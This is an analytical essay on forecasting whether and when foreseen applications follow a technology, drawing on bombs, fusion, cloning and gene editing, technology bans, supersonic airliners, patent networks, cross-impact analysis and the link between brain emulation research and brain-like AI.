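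Bhabha had no way of knowing how much was still undiscovered. In 1982, seven years after his deadline, researchers near Munich found, apparently by luck, that hot fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber suddenly holds its heat much better once the heating passes a threshold. Designers now rely on this effect. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Fusion’s 40-year heat puzzle faces a test in Massachusetts* (2026) reports that physicists are still working out how much heating SPARC will need to reach that state.

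Physicists thus overestimated how long the atomic bomb would take and greatly underestimated how long fusion power would take. Of the four conditions, the remaining cost seems the hardest to judge in advance, because it includes the cost of solving problems that nobody has met yet.

### Cloned and edited babies

Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected human cloning to follow, and most countries condemned or banned it. Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low".

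He is probably right that demand matters most, but risk and public revulsion surely also discouraged some people who might otherwise have been interested. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed embryos, so anyone cloning a child would have had to accept many failed pregnancies and perhaps damaged infants. Biology was not an absolute barrier, because Chinese researchers announced in 2018 that they had cloned macaque monkeys by a similar method.

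Gene-edited babies arrived much faster. Scientists described how to use CRISPR, a molecular tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, in June 2012. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

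Many countries prohibited both cloning and embryo editing, so prohibition alone does not explain well why only editing happened. Editing was easier to do despite the rules, because it added one step to ordinary in vitro fertilisation, a small team could carry it out, and He Jiankui found couples who were willing to take part because the fathers had HIV. He Jiankui also stood to become famous for being first, which may be the closest parallel in this case to the rivalry between states over the bomb.

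The six-year lag is only the time to the first instance. Embryo editing did not become a medical service, and the US Congress had already barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials. By 2025 some American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had begun raising money to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease.

### When prohibition works

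Sandberg examined a wide range of bans and concludes that they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties have a say. He adds that none of the bans was completely effective.

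Nuclear weapons and encryption differ mainly in how easily they spread. Governments could not keep the basic physics of the bomb secret, but they could restrict the materials and key components. The US government also tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a weapon for export purposes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites these rules as having held back private development and use until 1996. Sandberg counts them as a failure, because anybody could copy the algorithms and send them over the Internet. Both may be right, since the rules could have delayed commercial products for years without being able to stop the underlying mathematics from spreading.

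A ban doesn't need to reach every user if the technology depends on a few companies. The music industry managed to restrict consumer digital audio tape recorders, which a small number of electronics firms made. A 2006 American law hampered online gambling by stopping banks and card companies from handling the payments. File sharing had no such bottleneck, and it survived years of prosecution. Innovation in file sharing did slow, but Sandberg credits the arrival of cheap, convenient streaming, which gave users less reason to share files.

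The treaty against blinding lasers, agreed in October 1995 and in force since 1998, is the most encouraging example. The Red Cross welcomed it as the first time since 1868 that governments had banned a weapon of military interest before anyone used it in battle. But Sandberg notes that overall interest in such weapons appears low, and that armies have developed lasers that partly evade the rule by dazzling people or blinding sensors.

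The 1977 convention against hostile weather modification is a much weaker example. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, credits treaties with ending the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. This does not fit the dates well, because the United States stopped seeding clouds over Southeast Asia in 1972, five years before the convention. Sandberg's observation that the technology was limited and unreliable is a better explanation, since governments find it easy to give up a weapon that barely works.

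Prohibition also affects some stages of a technology more than others. Sandberg thinks that bans hinder research and commerce more than the technology itself, because scientists need grants and a good reputation, while criminals are already breaking the law. Decades of drug prohibition left illegal use widespread but drastically reduced research into what the drugs can do. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* similarly argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. The hydrogen bomb fits this view poorly, since its opponents intervened before anyone had a workable design and still lost.

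AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Maas lists several features that helped people abandon earlier technologies, such as a long development with no profitable product along the way, and finds them weak or missing in AI. The proposed international agreement relies on a more favourable feature, which is that few places can make advanced AI chips. But Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that inspectors would recognise a nuclear plant under construction but might struggle to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

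### Rewards that opposition can remove

Korzekwa was summarising work at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern that it would harm others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

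Geoengineering seems to meet most of the conditions for an irresistible application. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could stop global warming for $1–10 billion a year. The benefit to the world would reach $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, and a large country could gain at least tens of billions. Many governments could afford it, yet none has done it. According to AI Impacts, this is because governments want evidence of safety, while opposition from most climate scientists and some environmental groups prevents the experiments that might provide it.

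A professional norm of this kind lowers p for every capable country at once, because climate scientists read the same journals and respect the same senior colleagues. Such a norm can also break down quickly. After the prominent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on the idea in 2006, the number of papers on it grew more than twentyfold in two years.

Geoengineering lacks the rivalry that drove the bombs. A country may benefit without paying when its rival cools the planet, whereas a rival's hydrogen bomb leaves it worse off. Even a government with no scruples therefore has a reason to wait. Korzekwa isn't surprised that nobody has deployed the technology yet, since the harm from warming is still fairly low, but thinks the lack of research needs explaining.

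Similar doubts apply to the other two cases. Challenge trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but it is unclear how much of that value Pfizer or Moderna could have kept. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can sell. A technology may be worth trillions to humanity without tempting anyone in particular, and Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation.

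Nuclear power shows how opposition can change the reward for building a technology. Until about 1970, plants became cheaper to build as countries built more of them, which is usual for a new technology. Construction costs then began to rise, steeply in the United States and more gradually in France. Korzekwa thinks public opposition and regulation raised American costs tenfold, both directly and by leaving engineers fewer plants to learn from. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand probably contributed. Reactors became uncompetitive in many places where they had once looked like the obvious choice for new power stations, and Italy banned them altogether.

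In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen uses nuclear technology to challenge Bostrom's 2002 claim that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Bostrom had in mind mainly technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Nielsen replies that opposition has plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some kinds of nuclear technology, mostly by making them too expensive to develop, without an outright ban. A defender of Bostrom could say that these technologies therefore had no large commercial potential. But the defender would then be accepting Nielsen's main point, that commercial potential is "far from intrinsic to the technology" and that public sentiment, among other things, can radically alter it.

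The defence also prevents any failure from counting against the claim that large rewards are irresistible, because it treats every technology that fails as one whose reward was too small. A forecaster who wants to test the claim has to estimate the reward when A arrives, taking likely opposition into account, and not revise the estimate afterwards.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

The usual examples of coupling, like the lists of simultaneous inventions, leave out whatever never arrived, and this makes the link look more reliable than it is. Let r be the true share of expected applications that arrive, s the chance that a success enters the record, and f the chance that a failure does. The share of successes in the record is then

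rs / (rs + (1 − r)f).

If 30% of expected applications arrive, and historians record 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, 79% of the recorded cases will be successes. A researcher who counted every recorded case would still conclude that most expected applications arrive.

Maas gives reasons to think f is low. Proposed machines that nobody built are remembered only in footnotes. Some never reach the public record, and we may not realise that others were ever serious options. Historians also tend to assume that an abandoned technology could not have worked. His essay describes many abandoned technologies that people once took seriously, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the Internet and an orbiting ring of half a billion copper needles for relaying radio signals. He reports that many people at the time thought such technologies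 were inevitable.

But a collection of abandoned technologies is no better as a sample, since the collector chose them because they failed. The reasons given for their failure can also be doubtful. Maas says electric cars lost ground in America after the 1900s because buyers found petrol engines more masculine and wanted to go touring, but short battery range seems at least as likely a reason. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* is more cautious and separates the three cases the group has investigated from a longer list of merely plausible ones, including airships and nuclear explosions for construction.

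One of Maas's figures covers both the nuclear weapons programmes that produced a bomb and those that did not. Governments started or at least considered about 31 to 38 programmes and abandoned most of them. Ten states are known or widely believed to have built the bomb, between a quarter and a third of that number. The first atomic bomb came less than seven years after the discovery of fission, yet most states that considered building one never did. A high chance that somebody will take a step is weak evidence that a particular country or company will.

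The table in this section has the same defects as the lists it is meant to improve on. In its first five rows, three of the five applications arrived. Even if these were a random sample of expected applications, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. They are not a random sample, since all five are famous, and they are not independent, since many of the same physicists worked on both bombs for the same government. The result also depends on which examples are included. Adding the two rows from Sandberg's survey makes it three out of seven, and adding nuclear aircraft and death dust would make it three out of nine.

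The lags for the three successful applications are also suspiciously similar, at 6.6, 7.3 and 6.4 years, but they don't show that obvious applications generally take about seven years. A wartime crash programme, a superpower's reply to its rival and one scientist's secret experiment share no process that would make them take equally long, and other reasonable start and end dates would make the lags differ more.

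The cases show that a foreseen application can arrive within a decade despite a high cost, expert opposition or a legal ban, and that physical constraints can delay one for generations even when governments and investors badly want it. They cannot show how likely a new technology is to bring a particular application. Estimating that would require collecting the predictions made when each earlier technology appeared and checking what became of all of them, including the forgotten ones.

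## Estimating the lag between coupled technologies

Few records of past inventions include the failures, so forecasters have mostly estimated lags without relying on those records. Some project one technology's performance from another's. Others use patents to measure how invention in one field contributes to invention in another, or ask experts how much one event would change the chances of another.

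### Trends that lead and trends that follow

Suppose one technology regularly reaches each level of performance some years before another. A forecaster can shift the first technology's curve to the right by that number of years and use it to predict the second. If v_A(t) is the performance of the leading technology in year t and L is the lag, the forecast for the follower is

v_B(t) = v_A(t − L).

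With a lag of ten years, today's data give forecasts up to ten years ahead. Going further requires extrapolating the leader as well.

*Methods of Technological Forecasting*, François Hetman's 1977 survey for NATO's aerospace research group AGARD, calls this method trend correlation. Its example is a chart on which the speeds of transport aircraft trail those of combat aircraft. Aircraft were a natural example because air forces paid for new engines and airframes that manufacturers could later adapt for airliners. Forecasters had been developing such techniques for nearly two decades. Ralph Lenz's 1959 master's thesis at MIT, *A development of explicit methods in technological forecasting*, was an early attempt to make the subject systematic, and he followed it with a report for the US Air Force in 1962.

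Hetman's chart marks Mach 2.2 and Mach 2.7 (2.2 and 2.7 times the speed of sound), the speeds that designers had planned for Concorde and its American rival. The dates when aircraft entered service give a clearer test than a smooth curve:

| Threshold | First military aircraft | First airliner | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mph | Hawker Hurricane, December 1937 | Lockheed Constellation, February 1946 | 8 years |
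| Jet engines | Messerschmitt Me 262, mid-1944 | De Havilland Comet, May 1952 | 8 years |
| Speed of sound | North American F-100, September 1954 | Concorde, January 1976 | 21 years |
| Mach 2 | Lockheed F-104, February 1958 | Concorde, January 1976 | 18 years |
| Mach 3 | Lockheed SR-71, January 1966 | None | More than 60 years |

A forecaster who trusted the first two lags in 1958 would have expected supersonic airliners by 1962 and Mach 2 airliners by 1966. Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, ten years after the forecast date for Mach 2 airliners.

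Two similar lags are weak evidence that the lag is regular. If the next lag comes from the same process as the first two, it is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest of the three, so it has a one in three chance of exceeding both. With n earlier cases, the chance that the next lag exceeds them all is 1/(n + 1). Reducing this to 5% would take 19 comparable cases, far more than anyone has for most pairs of technologies.

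The estimate should include the Mach 3 airliner, even though nobody has built one. Leaving it out gives a median lag of 13 years, while counting it as a lag of at least 60 years raises the median to 18. Even the second figure makes the method look better than it is, because it treats the two Concorde lags as separate cases although the same aircraft ended both.

Airlines had bought faster aircraft as long as speed also helped them carry passengers cheaply, which it no longer did above the speed of sound. Concorde carried about 100 people and burned several times as much fuel per seat as a jumbo jet, and its sonic boom kept it from flying at full speed over most land. Congress stopped funding the American rival in 1971, six years before Hetman's survey appeared. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last passenger flights were in 2003.

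Novick and Pardee (1969) had observed in *Reducing Lead-Time Through Improved Technological Forecasting* that the factor limiting progress can change as performance rises. They suggested that the engine may limit progress in aircraft at some speeds and heat-resistant materials at higher ones. For airliners, the limiting factors became cost and noise, and forecasters could have learned little about either from the speed of fighters.

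Interest in supersonic airliners continued after Concorde sold poorly. Around 1989, NASA's John White wrote in *Technology* that there was a steady demand for fast travel, even at premium fares. He reported design studies for an airliner that would carry up to 300 people across the Pacific at Mach 2.0 to 3.2, with little or no surcharge. Each aircraft would cost more than $200 million if manufacturers built 500. White acknowledged that engineers still had to reduce the noise, the sonic boom and the effects on the atmosphere, and that someone had to pay the high development costs. NASA ended its research programme on such an airliner in 1999.

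The American company Boom flew a small supersonic demonstrator in January 2025, and that June President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on civil supersonic flight over land. But Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is designed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, which is slower than Concorde. As of December 2026, no supersonic airliner is in service.

Combat aircraft also stopped getting faster. Another of Hetman's charts took orbital velocity, about 17,400 mph, as the natural limit to their speed, but the fighters now in production are slower than the SR-71 was in 1966. Air forces came to care more about stealth, sensors and range than speed. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a US National Research Council report, warned that extrapolation becomes less reliable when the forces behind a trend change. Trend correlation depends on two trends, and a change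 in the forces behind either one makes it less reliable.

A forecaster also has to compare the two technologies at the same stage of development. Novick and Pardee listed the events that a point on a forecaster's graph might represent, from an analysis showing that a device would violate no physical law to the first units off a production line, and these can be years apart. The lag between supersonic fighters and supersonic airliners is 21 years if both are dated from entry into service. It is 28 years from the first supersonic flight of any aircraft, in October 1947, to Concorde's first passenger service. It is only 15 years from the first supersonic fighter's entry into service to the first supersonic test flight of an airliner, the Soviet Tu-144, in June 1969.

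Hetman pointed out that the leading and following devices rarely reach exactly the same performance, even at the same stage, so the forecaster has to interpolate between data points to find the lag. He thought the method strictly applied only when the data showed that one development caused the other or that both had a common cause.

In the aircraft record, no airliner crossed any of the five thresholds before a military aircraft did, which fits well with the idea that military aircraft were a necessary precursor. The record gives much less support to the idea that airliners follow after a consistent interval.

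### Invention upstream and downstream

A single pair of technologies provides only a few lags to measure. Patents provide far more data because each one cites earlier patents, and these citations show roughly which fields draw on which. For example, if battery patents often cite electrochemistry patents, electrochemistry is upstream of batteries.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used this idea in *Innovation Network* (2016), a study of 1.8 million US patents. They mapped the links between fields from citations made between 1975 and 1994, and then used the map to predict how much each field would patent after 1995. In simplified form, the prediction for field j in year t is

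P_j(t) = Σ_k Σ_a F_kj(a) P_k(t − a).

Here P_k(t − a) is the number of patents obtained in an upstream field k a years earlier, and F_kj(a) is the number of patents in field j that each of those patents has typically led to after a years. Suppose inventors obtained 1,000 electrochemistry patents three years ago, and each such patent usually leads to 0.02 battery patents after three years. Those electrochemistry patents then account for 20 of the battery patents predicted for this year. The sum adds the contributions from every upstream field at every lag.

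Acemoglu and his colleagues found that growth in upstream patenting strongly predicted later patenting downstream. Their method includes the lag in the prediction as a spread of delays across thousands of patents, so it doesn't give a single waiting time between one invention and another.

A strong association is less useful to a forecaster if a field's own history already gives nearly the same prediction. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested this with US patents from 1836 to 2017, predicting years they had not used to fit their model. Including the fields on which a field relies improved predictability by 20% on average over simpler models that ignored these links. The gain rose to 28% when they supplied the neighbouring fields' actual future rates of innovation, but a real forecaster would not have those, so the 20%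 figure is the relevant one. Upstream progress is therefore useful information, but it leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

Citations miss some of the connections between fields. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) analysed the text of 6.5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2021. A sector responded fairly quickly when neighbouring sectors became more innovative. Stronger links within the network of innovators took longer to affect a sector, but their effect lasted longer. Over the long run, the two influences mattered about equally. This suggests that the lag should be shorter between fields whose engineers already use each other's work than between fields whose engineers don't yet.

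Patent counts measure activity in a field, so using them to forecast when a particular technology will arrive requires an extra assumption about how that activity affects the chance of invention. Suppose an invention has a constant 10% chance of appearing each year, for an average wait of ten years. If upstream progress makes inventors in the field 20% more productive, and this raises the yearly chance to 12%, the average wait falls to a little over eight years. But the chance of solving a particular problem need not rise in proportion to the number of patents; fusion research, for example, has been productive for decades but has not yet produced a power plant.

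Patenting can also rise in two fields because of a common cause. A jump in oil prices might bring money into both electrochemistry and batteries, and electrochemistry, the upstream field, might respond sooner.

### Asking experts how events affect each other

Performance trends and patents are little help with a technology that has no close precedent, so forecasters have to rely on expert judgment. In the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Critics complained that such surveys treated each future event as independent of the others.

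Cross-impact analysis, which asks how each event would change the probability of the others, was partly a reply to this complaint. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Theodore Gordon (1994) dates it to his work with Olaf Helmer in 1966. They first turned the idea into a game called Future. Each card described an event and its probability, and a die roll decided whether it happened. The back of the card showed how the event would change the chances of others. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes their best strategy was to invest in a less obvious event that would help bring about the one they wanted.

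In 1968, Gordon and Hayward programmed a computer to do the same thing. *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (Schindler, 1979) describes their procedure. They listed the events and estimated each one's initial probability and date. For every pair, they judged whether one event would help or hinder the other, and how strongly. The computer used random numbers to decide which events occurred, adjusting the probabilities of the remaining events as it went. After a thousand runs, they took the share of runs in which an event occurred as its revised probability.

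Their adjustment formula can take the form

P′ = P + mS((T − t)/T) P(1 − P).

P is the initial probability that an event happens within T years, and P′ is its probability after another event occurs in year t. S is the strength of the effect, from 0 to 1, and m is +1 if the other event helps and −1 if it hinders. Schindler gives an equivalent quadratic but prints the two signs the wrong way round, so a helpful event would lower the probability. The formula allowed for a lag only through the fraction (T − t)/T, which makes an early event matter more than a late one.

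The formula can raise a probability by at most 25 percentage points, from 50% to 75%, when another event occurs immediately and has the strongest possible effect. The futurist Selwyn Enzer objected that an event with a very low initial probability could never receive a large boost, however much another event helped it.

This is a serious problem for coupled technologies. Suppose A has a 5% chance of arriving, B is impossible without A, and B has an 80% chance if A arrives. B then has a 4% chance overall. When A occurs, the formula can raise B's chance only to about 8%, when it should be 80%. Gordon and Hayward also assumed that an event that failed to occur had no effect on the others, so if A never arrives, B keeps its 4% chance when it should have none. They marked some events as likely or necessary predecessors, but the program used these marks only to decide which events to evaluate first.

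They tried the method on the American decision to deploy Minuteman nuclear missiles and on the future of transport, supplying the estimates themselves in both cases. Because they already knew what had happened with Minuteman, that exercise could show how the method worked but not how well it predicted.

Later versions replaced the quadratic formula with odds. The odds of an event are P/(1 − P), so a probability of 25% means odds of 0.33 and a probability of 60% means odds of 1.5. If experts think one event would raise another's probability from 25% to 60%, the program multiplies the second event's odds by 4.5 when the first occurs. It uses a separate multiplier when the first does not occur. Odds can grow without limit while the probability stays below 1, so even a very unlikely event can become likely. In SMIC, a French version from 1974, experts directly estimate the probability of an event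 both if another occurs and if it does not.

The order in which the computer decides events still affects the answer. In Gordon's example from the chemical industry, experts put the chance of declining returns on conventional research at 20%, or 40% if governments intervened more in innovation. When he made intervention certain and ran the program again, the result was only 29%. The chance that computers would take over much chemical research rose from 25% to 30%, but the experts had estimated 35% if governments intervened.

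The other four events all ended up about halfway between the experts' original and conditional estimates, probably because the program processes events in random order. Half the time, it determines the outcome of the second event before the first, so the first can't influence it. That may be acceptable for two events that could come in either order, but it understates the effect of a necessary precursor, which always comes first.

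The method also requires many conditional estimates: n² − n for n events, or 90 for ten events and 1,560 for forty. Gordon warns that people are likely to lose attention before finishing. The estimates cover only pairs of events, so they cannot properly represent an invention like the aeroplane, which needed both a light engine and a means of control. Gordon also acknowledges that nobody had shown conditional estimates to be more accurate than ordinary ones.

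### Making the probabilities agree

People can easily give conditional probabilities that contradict each other. In one of Gordon's examples, event n has a probability of 0.50, which rises to 0.75 if event m occurs. Whether these numbers are consistent depends on what the 0.50 means. Some users of the method ask experts to judge each event assuming that none of the others has happened. The 0.50 is then the probability of n without m, and the two numbers are consistent whatever the probability of m.

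Others ask for an overall probability that allows for everything else that might happen. P(n) then covers futures with and without m, as in Mokyr's formula for an invention and the knowledge behind it, so P(n | m) P(m) cannot exceed P(n).

In Gordon's figures, n has a probability of 0.50 overall and 0.75 if m occurs. The probability that both occur, 0.75 × P(m), can't exceed 0.50, so P(m) can be at most two-thirds. If P(m) were 0.80, n and m would occur together in 60% of possible futures, even though n occurs in only 50%. If P(m) is exactly two-thirds, n never occurs without m, so m is a necessary precursor.

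Gordon tells users to check each conditional estimate against limits of this kind. For instance, if n has an overall probability of 0.50 and m of 0.60, P(n | m) must lie between 0.17 and 0.83. But estimates can pass this test and still be inconsistent with each other. In his chemical example, a sixfold expansion in the use of plastics has a probability of 0.15 and would raise the chance of more government intervention from 0.20 to 0.30, so the chance of both events is 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. But intervention would lower the chance of the expansion from 0.15 to 0.10, which gives 0.20 × 0.10, or 2%, for the same probability.

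The experts' reasoning was still sensible. More plastic might lead to demands for regulation, and regulation might then reduce the use of plastic. These are causal claims, so both can be true even though the effects run in opposite directions. Conditional probabilities must change in the same direction, because if learning of m makes n more likely, learning of n must make m more likely too. The question "If event m occurs, what is the new probability of event n?" does not specify whether the expert should estimate a conditional probability or a causal effect. For coupled technologies, a forecaster who sees A arrive needs the conditional probability of B, while a funder deciding whether to bring A about needs A's causal effect on B.

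Forecasters can avoid arithmetical contradictions by arranging the questions as a tree. They first estimate the chance of m, then the chance of n on the branches with and without m. These three numbers determine the overall chance of n. If m has a probability of 0.60, and n has a probability of 0.75 with m and 0.125 without it, the overall probability of n is 0.50. If a forecaster raised m to 0.80 but kept the 0.75 and the 0.50, the probability of n without m would have to be negative, so one of the estimates would have to change.

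*Conditional Trees* (2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used such trees to examine the debate about risks from AI. Researchers asked 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting, which nearer-term events would most change their minds. These interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each would change their forecast of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. By this measure, the average question from the trees was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

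The study is good evidence that careful interviews produce better questions. It can't show whether the conditional forecasts were accurate, since nobody will know the outcome for decades. Conditional forecasts are hard to score even over short periods, because a forecast can be tested only if its condition is met.

Trees can also represent combinations that a table of pairs leaves out, but a complete tree grows even faster than the table. Ten yes-or-no questions in sequence require 1,023 estimates, so forecasters follow only the branches that seem most important.

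### Working out a date for B

A yes-or-no tree needs one more step to answer the question that usually matters, which is when B will arrive. The forecaster has to give probabilities for A's date and for the lag, including the possibility that B never follows. If B needs A, the chance that B has arrived by the end of year T is

P(B by T) = Σ_t P(A arrives in t) × P(L ≤ T − t).

Suppose A is equally likely to arrive in each year from 2028 to 2032. B follows two years later with a probability of 0.5, five years later with a probability of 0.3, and never with a probability of 0.2. The chance of B by the end of 2033 depends on A's date as follows:

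| Year A arrives | Probability | Lags short enough | Chance of B by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.2 | Two or five years | 0.8 |
| 2029 | 0.2 | Two years | 0.5 |
| 2030 | 0.2 | Two years | 0.5 |
| 2031 | 0.2 | Two years | 0.5 |
| 2032 | 0.2 | None | 0 |

Multiplying each chance by 0.2 and adding the results gives 0.46.

The chance that B has arrived does not pass one-half until 2034, when it reaches 0.62. A's average date is 2030, and the average lag is about three years when B does follow, so adding the two averages gives a misleadingly early date of 2033.

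Whether A has appeared is a useful signal several years before the deadline for B, so the estimate should change as news arrives. If A appears in 2028, the chance of B by the end of 2033 rises from 0.46 to 0.80. If A has not appeared by the end of 2030, only 2031 and 2032 remain, and the chance falls to 0.25.

B's absence is also evidence about the lag. If A arrives in 2028 and B has not followed by the end of 2030, the two-year lag is ruled out. The five-year lag and the possibility that B never comes had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, so the chance of B by the end of 2033 falls from 0.80 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.60.

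The 0.2 for "never" is the hardest number to estimate, because histories of successful inventions leave such cases out. A forecaster who learned the lags from successes alone would spread that 0.2 over the other two possibilities and put the chance of B by the end of 2033 at about 0.58 instead of 0.46. If the true chance of "never" were 0.4, and the two lags kept the same relative weights, the chance of B by then would be about 0.35.

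The National Research Council describes a procedure that could help, which Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong designed for forecasting by analogy in general. The forecaster asks at least five experts to list past cases and rate how similar each is to the present one, then applies a rule fixed in advance to turn their answers into a forecast. To estimate a lag this way, the forecaster would have to ask explicitly for cases in which the expected technology never came.

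The calculation also assumes that B can arrive only through A. Suppose there is a separate 10% chance that engineers reach B by another route before the end of 2033. The overall chance of B by then rises from 0.46 to about 0.51. If A has not arrived by the end of 2030, the chance of B is about 0.33 rather than 0.25, so A's absence is weaker evidence that B will not arrive by the end of 2033.

Finally, the sum treats the lag as independent of A's date, which it may not be. If A comes early because investors have put a lot of money into the whole field, that money will probably shorten the wait for B too. If A comes late because the field has run out of money or ideas, the wait for B will probably be longer, and even the 0.25 would be too high. Models that forecast a series of AI milestones have the same problem at every step.

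## Whether brain emulation research would bring brain-like AI first

Bostrom's main example of a coupling is a chain of two links: emulating a brain requires partial knowledge of how brains work, and that knowledge tempts others to build neuromorphic AI. Which technology comes first depends on two lags. If neuromorphic AI arrives L_N years after the knowledge becomes usable, and the emulation arrives L_E years after it, neuromorphic AI comes first when

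L_N < L_E.

The first link in this chain implies only that L_E is greater than zero. The second implies that L_N is short. Suppose the knowledge becomes usable in 2035, AI developers need five years to exploit it, and the emulation project needs fifteen years to finish. Neuromorphic AI then arrives in 2040 and the emulation in 2050. But if the project has already scanned a human brain by 2035 and lacks only the knowledge, it might finish in 2037, three years before neuromorphic AI. Both links hold in this second case, but emulation comes first, which is the reverse of the order that worried Bostrom.

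### Where usable knowledge would appear

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides the work into three stages. In the first, technicians scan a preserved brain. Most workshop participants thought the images would have to show details about 5 nanometres across, in slices 50 nanometres thick. In the second stage, software traces each neuron in the images, finds the synapses through which neurons signal to each other, and estimates how each one behaves. In the third, a computer simulates the brain, together with a body and surroundings for it to interact with.

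| Stage | What researchers must learn | What AI developers might use |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | How to image a whole brain finely enough | The wiring of particular circuits |
| Interpret | How the visible structure of a neuron or synapse determines its behaviour | Rules for how neurons respond and how their connections change |
| Simulate | How much biological detail a working model needs | Simplified models of circuits and of learning |

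The last column goes further than the roadmap, but Sandberg and Bostrom did expect AI to benefit. One reason they gave for pursuing emulation was that partial results could support neuromorphic engineering, with possible uses in pattern recognition and AI. Six years later, Bostrom was treating this kind of neuromorphic engineering as a danger.

The roadmap's milestones support the first link. In the first phase, researchers develop their methods on small samples and find out how much detail an emulation needs. They produce partial brain emulations, such as a working copy of a retina or of one circuit in the visual cortex, before they emulate a worm. In the second phase, they scale up through insects, mice and larger mammals to humans. Much of the reusable knowledge would therefore exist before most of the scaling up was done, which would make L_E long.

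AI developers would probably be most interested in what emulation researchers learned about how much biological detail an emulation needs. Emulation is practical only if there is some scale below which the details stop mattering. For example, a simple rule for how a synapse affects signals might replace all of its chemistry. Such a rule would be a compact description of what the synapse computes, which engineers could reuse without scanning a brain.

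Models that leave out more detail need less computing power but more understanding. A project short of computing power would therefore have more reason to seek the knowledge that is easiest to reuse, and cheaper computing would give it less reason to. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the first emulations might have to include a lot of unnecessary detail, because nobody would yet know what to leave out.

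### Whether a project could copy a brain without understanding it

The first link would fail if researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it works. Sandberg and Bostrom came close to proposing this. They hypothesized that an emulation needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, but no insight into how the parts produce intelligence. For example, if rhythmic activity across the brain were important for thought, a correct simulation of the neurons would reproduce the rhythm even if nobody knew its function.

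The roadmap also acknowledges that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to decide which data to collect, and they need to know something about higher-level behaviour to tell whether a simulation is working. This supports a weak form of the first link, but leaves open whether the understanding would be enough to help anyone build AI.

A comment in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, gives a reason to think brain emulation research might not bring brain-like AI first. The comment compares emulation to stealing a technology rather than designing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people learning to pick the lock would have no nanotechnology until they succeeded. On this view, partial progress toward emulation yields little besides better microscopes.

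The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) takes the opposite view. It defines a partial brain emulation as anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, including the methods and knowledge needed to make it. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would qualify. The post argues that researchers will get the data gradually, because some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rarer, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days. According to the post, scientists will solve the easier parts first and may spend decades on the rest, and AI developers can use whatever is available in the meantime.

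This argument describes neuroscience better than the view that brain research yields nothing until the last step, since researchers already publish models of individual circuits. But it shows only that partial results will come first. It doesn't show that the easy parts are the useful ones, and a project could solve most of the problems on the list without learning anything an AI developer wanted.

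The post also considers a project that tries to copy a brain without understanding it. It grants that this is logically possible, since someone with a perfect atomic scanner could record and simulate every atom in a brain. But this would be hopelessly impractical, and the usual proposals for making emulation easier involve some abstraction, such as a reusable general model of a neuron. Researchers would also want to test their methods on small pieces of brain. A team that could copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the brain's thinking, and that piece might be useful to AI developers when trained on its own.

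Current plans for emulation fit this argument quite well. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) concludes that nobody will be able to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain for the foreseeable future. It proposes studying small animals in which researchers can measure both structure and activity, learning how structure determines activity, and applying the resulting model to scans of larger brains. That model would be general knowledge about neurons, and researchers would need it before they could emulate a human brain.

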